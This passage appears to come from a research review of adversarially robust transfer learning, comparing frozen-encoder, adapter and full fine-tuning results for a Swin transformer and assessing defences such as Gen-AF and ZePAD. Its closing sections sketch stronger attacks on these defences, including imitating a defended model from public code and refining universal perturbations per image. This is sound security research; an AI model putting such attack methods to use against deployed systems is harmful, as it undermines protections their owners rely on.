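A developer can start from an encoder already trained to resist attack, instead of removing weaknesses later. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two transformers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet and continued adversarial training on five new tasks. They attacked each finished model directly, so their results measure how vulnerable those models are, not whether attacks built on the pretrained model transfer to them.

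The table shows results for one of these models, a Swin transformer, with a budget of 8. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Task | New head, frozen encoder | Adapters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.8%, 53.4% | 83.2%, 57.8% | 76.3%, 50.2% |
| Dogs | 88.0%, 34.2% | 85.0%, 36.8% | 65.3%, 24.5% |
| Flowers | 80.7%, 41.6% | 83.0%, 49.9% | 80.1%, 48.4% |
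| CIFAR-10 | 85.5%, 35.2% | 92.1%, 58.9% | 91.5%, 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2%, 24.8% | 75.1%, 36.9% | 72.4%, 36.2% |

Robustness can carry over to a new task. When the encoder is frozen, most of the model's robustness must come from pretraining, because only the head is trained. On Caltech256 and Dogs, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, even adversarial training of all the weights gave worse robustness than freezing the encoder. On the small CIFAR images, updating the encoder improved robustness a lot.

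Adapters gave the best robustness on four of the five tasks. Zheng and colleagues had found that adapters also preserve more of an ordinary encoder's weaknesses than full fine-tuning does. Both results make sense if adapters preserve more of the encoder's existing behaviour, whether robust or fragile.

The new head's starting weights can also affect how much robustness survives fine-tuning. On the Dogs dataset, Zhao and Bagchi first trained a robust head on the frozen encoder and then trained all the weights. This raised accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 36.6%. A randomly initialised head may push the encoder away from its robust features early in training.

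Ordinary fine-tuning preserves robustness much less reliably. According to Zhao and Bagchi, earlier research showed that some robustness can survive it, but high robustness requires adversarial fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, and reports that models lose robustness as they fit the new task. This agrees with what Nern and colleagues found when they fully fine-tuned their robust CIFAR-100 encoder.

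Adversarial fine-tuning is slow. Full fine-tuning on Caltech256 took 2.3 hours with clean images and 13.5 hours with a seven-step attack. Replacing that attack with a single gradient step cut the time to about a quarter and lowered the Swin model's robustness by an average of 1.4 points at a budget of 8. Adding a random start to the single step made no useful difference. Average robustness was 53.3% with it and 53.7% without it. In training from scratch, a random start can add more than 7 points. Robust pretraining therefore seems to make it less important where the training attack starts, but Zhao and Bagchi did not try a learned start.

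### Attacks the defences have not faced

| Defence | Attack made on the public encoder | Attacker who knows the defence | Direct attack on the final weights | Learned start refined on each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-AF | Yes, five universal attacks | No | No | No |
| ZePAD | Yes, the same five | Partly, knows both public encoders | No | No |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, Zhao and Bagchi | No | Yes, has the final weights | Yes | No |

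The results for Gen-AF and ZePAD therefore show that attacks transfer less well, but not that the models are less vulnerable overall. ZePAD's small ResNet18 encoders kept 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a transferred attack with a budget of 10. Zhao and Bagchi's larger, robustly pretrained transformer kept about 60% under a direct attack with a smaller budget of 8. The models and training differ, but it would be surprising if ZePAD stayed close to 78% against an attacker who had its weights.

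An attacker could do better than the attacks in these tests without those weights. Both defences have published code, so the attacker could apply Gen-AF to the public encoder with another dataset and attack the result. Against ZePAD, the attacker could tune several public encoders in the same way and look for a single perturbation that works on all of them. Tan and colleagues tried this kind of imitation against their own defence, a secret rearrangement of a language model's weights, and it helped the attacker only a little.

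An attacker could also use the universal perturbations in these tests as learned starting points. The attacker would take one that still partly works on imitation copies of the defended model, then refine it on those copies for each image. Comparing this attack with one that starts from random noise and takes the same number of steps would show whether a defence that blocks the unrefined perturbation also removes its value as a starting point.
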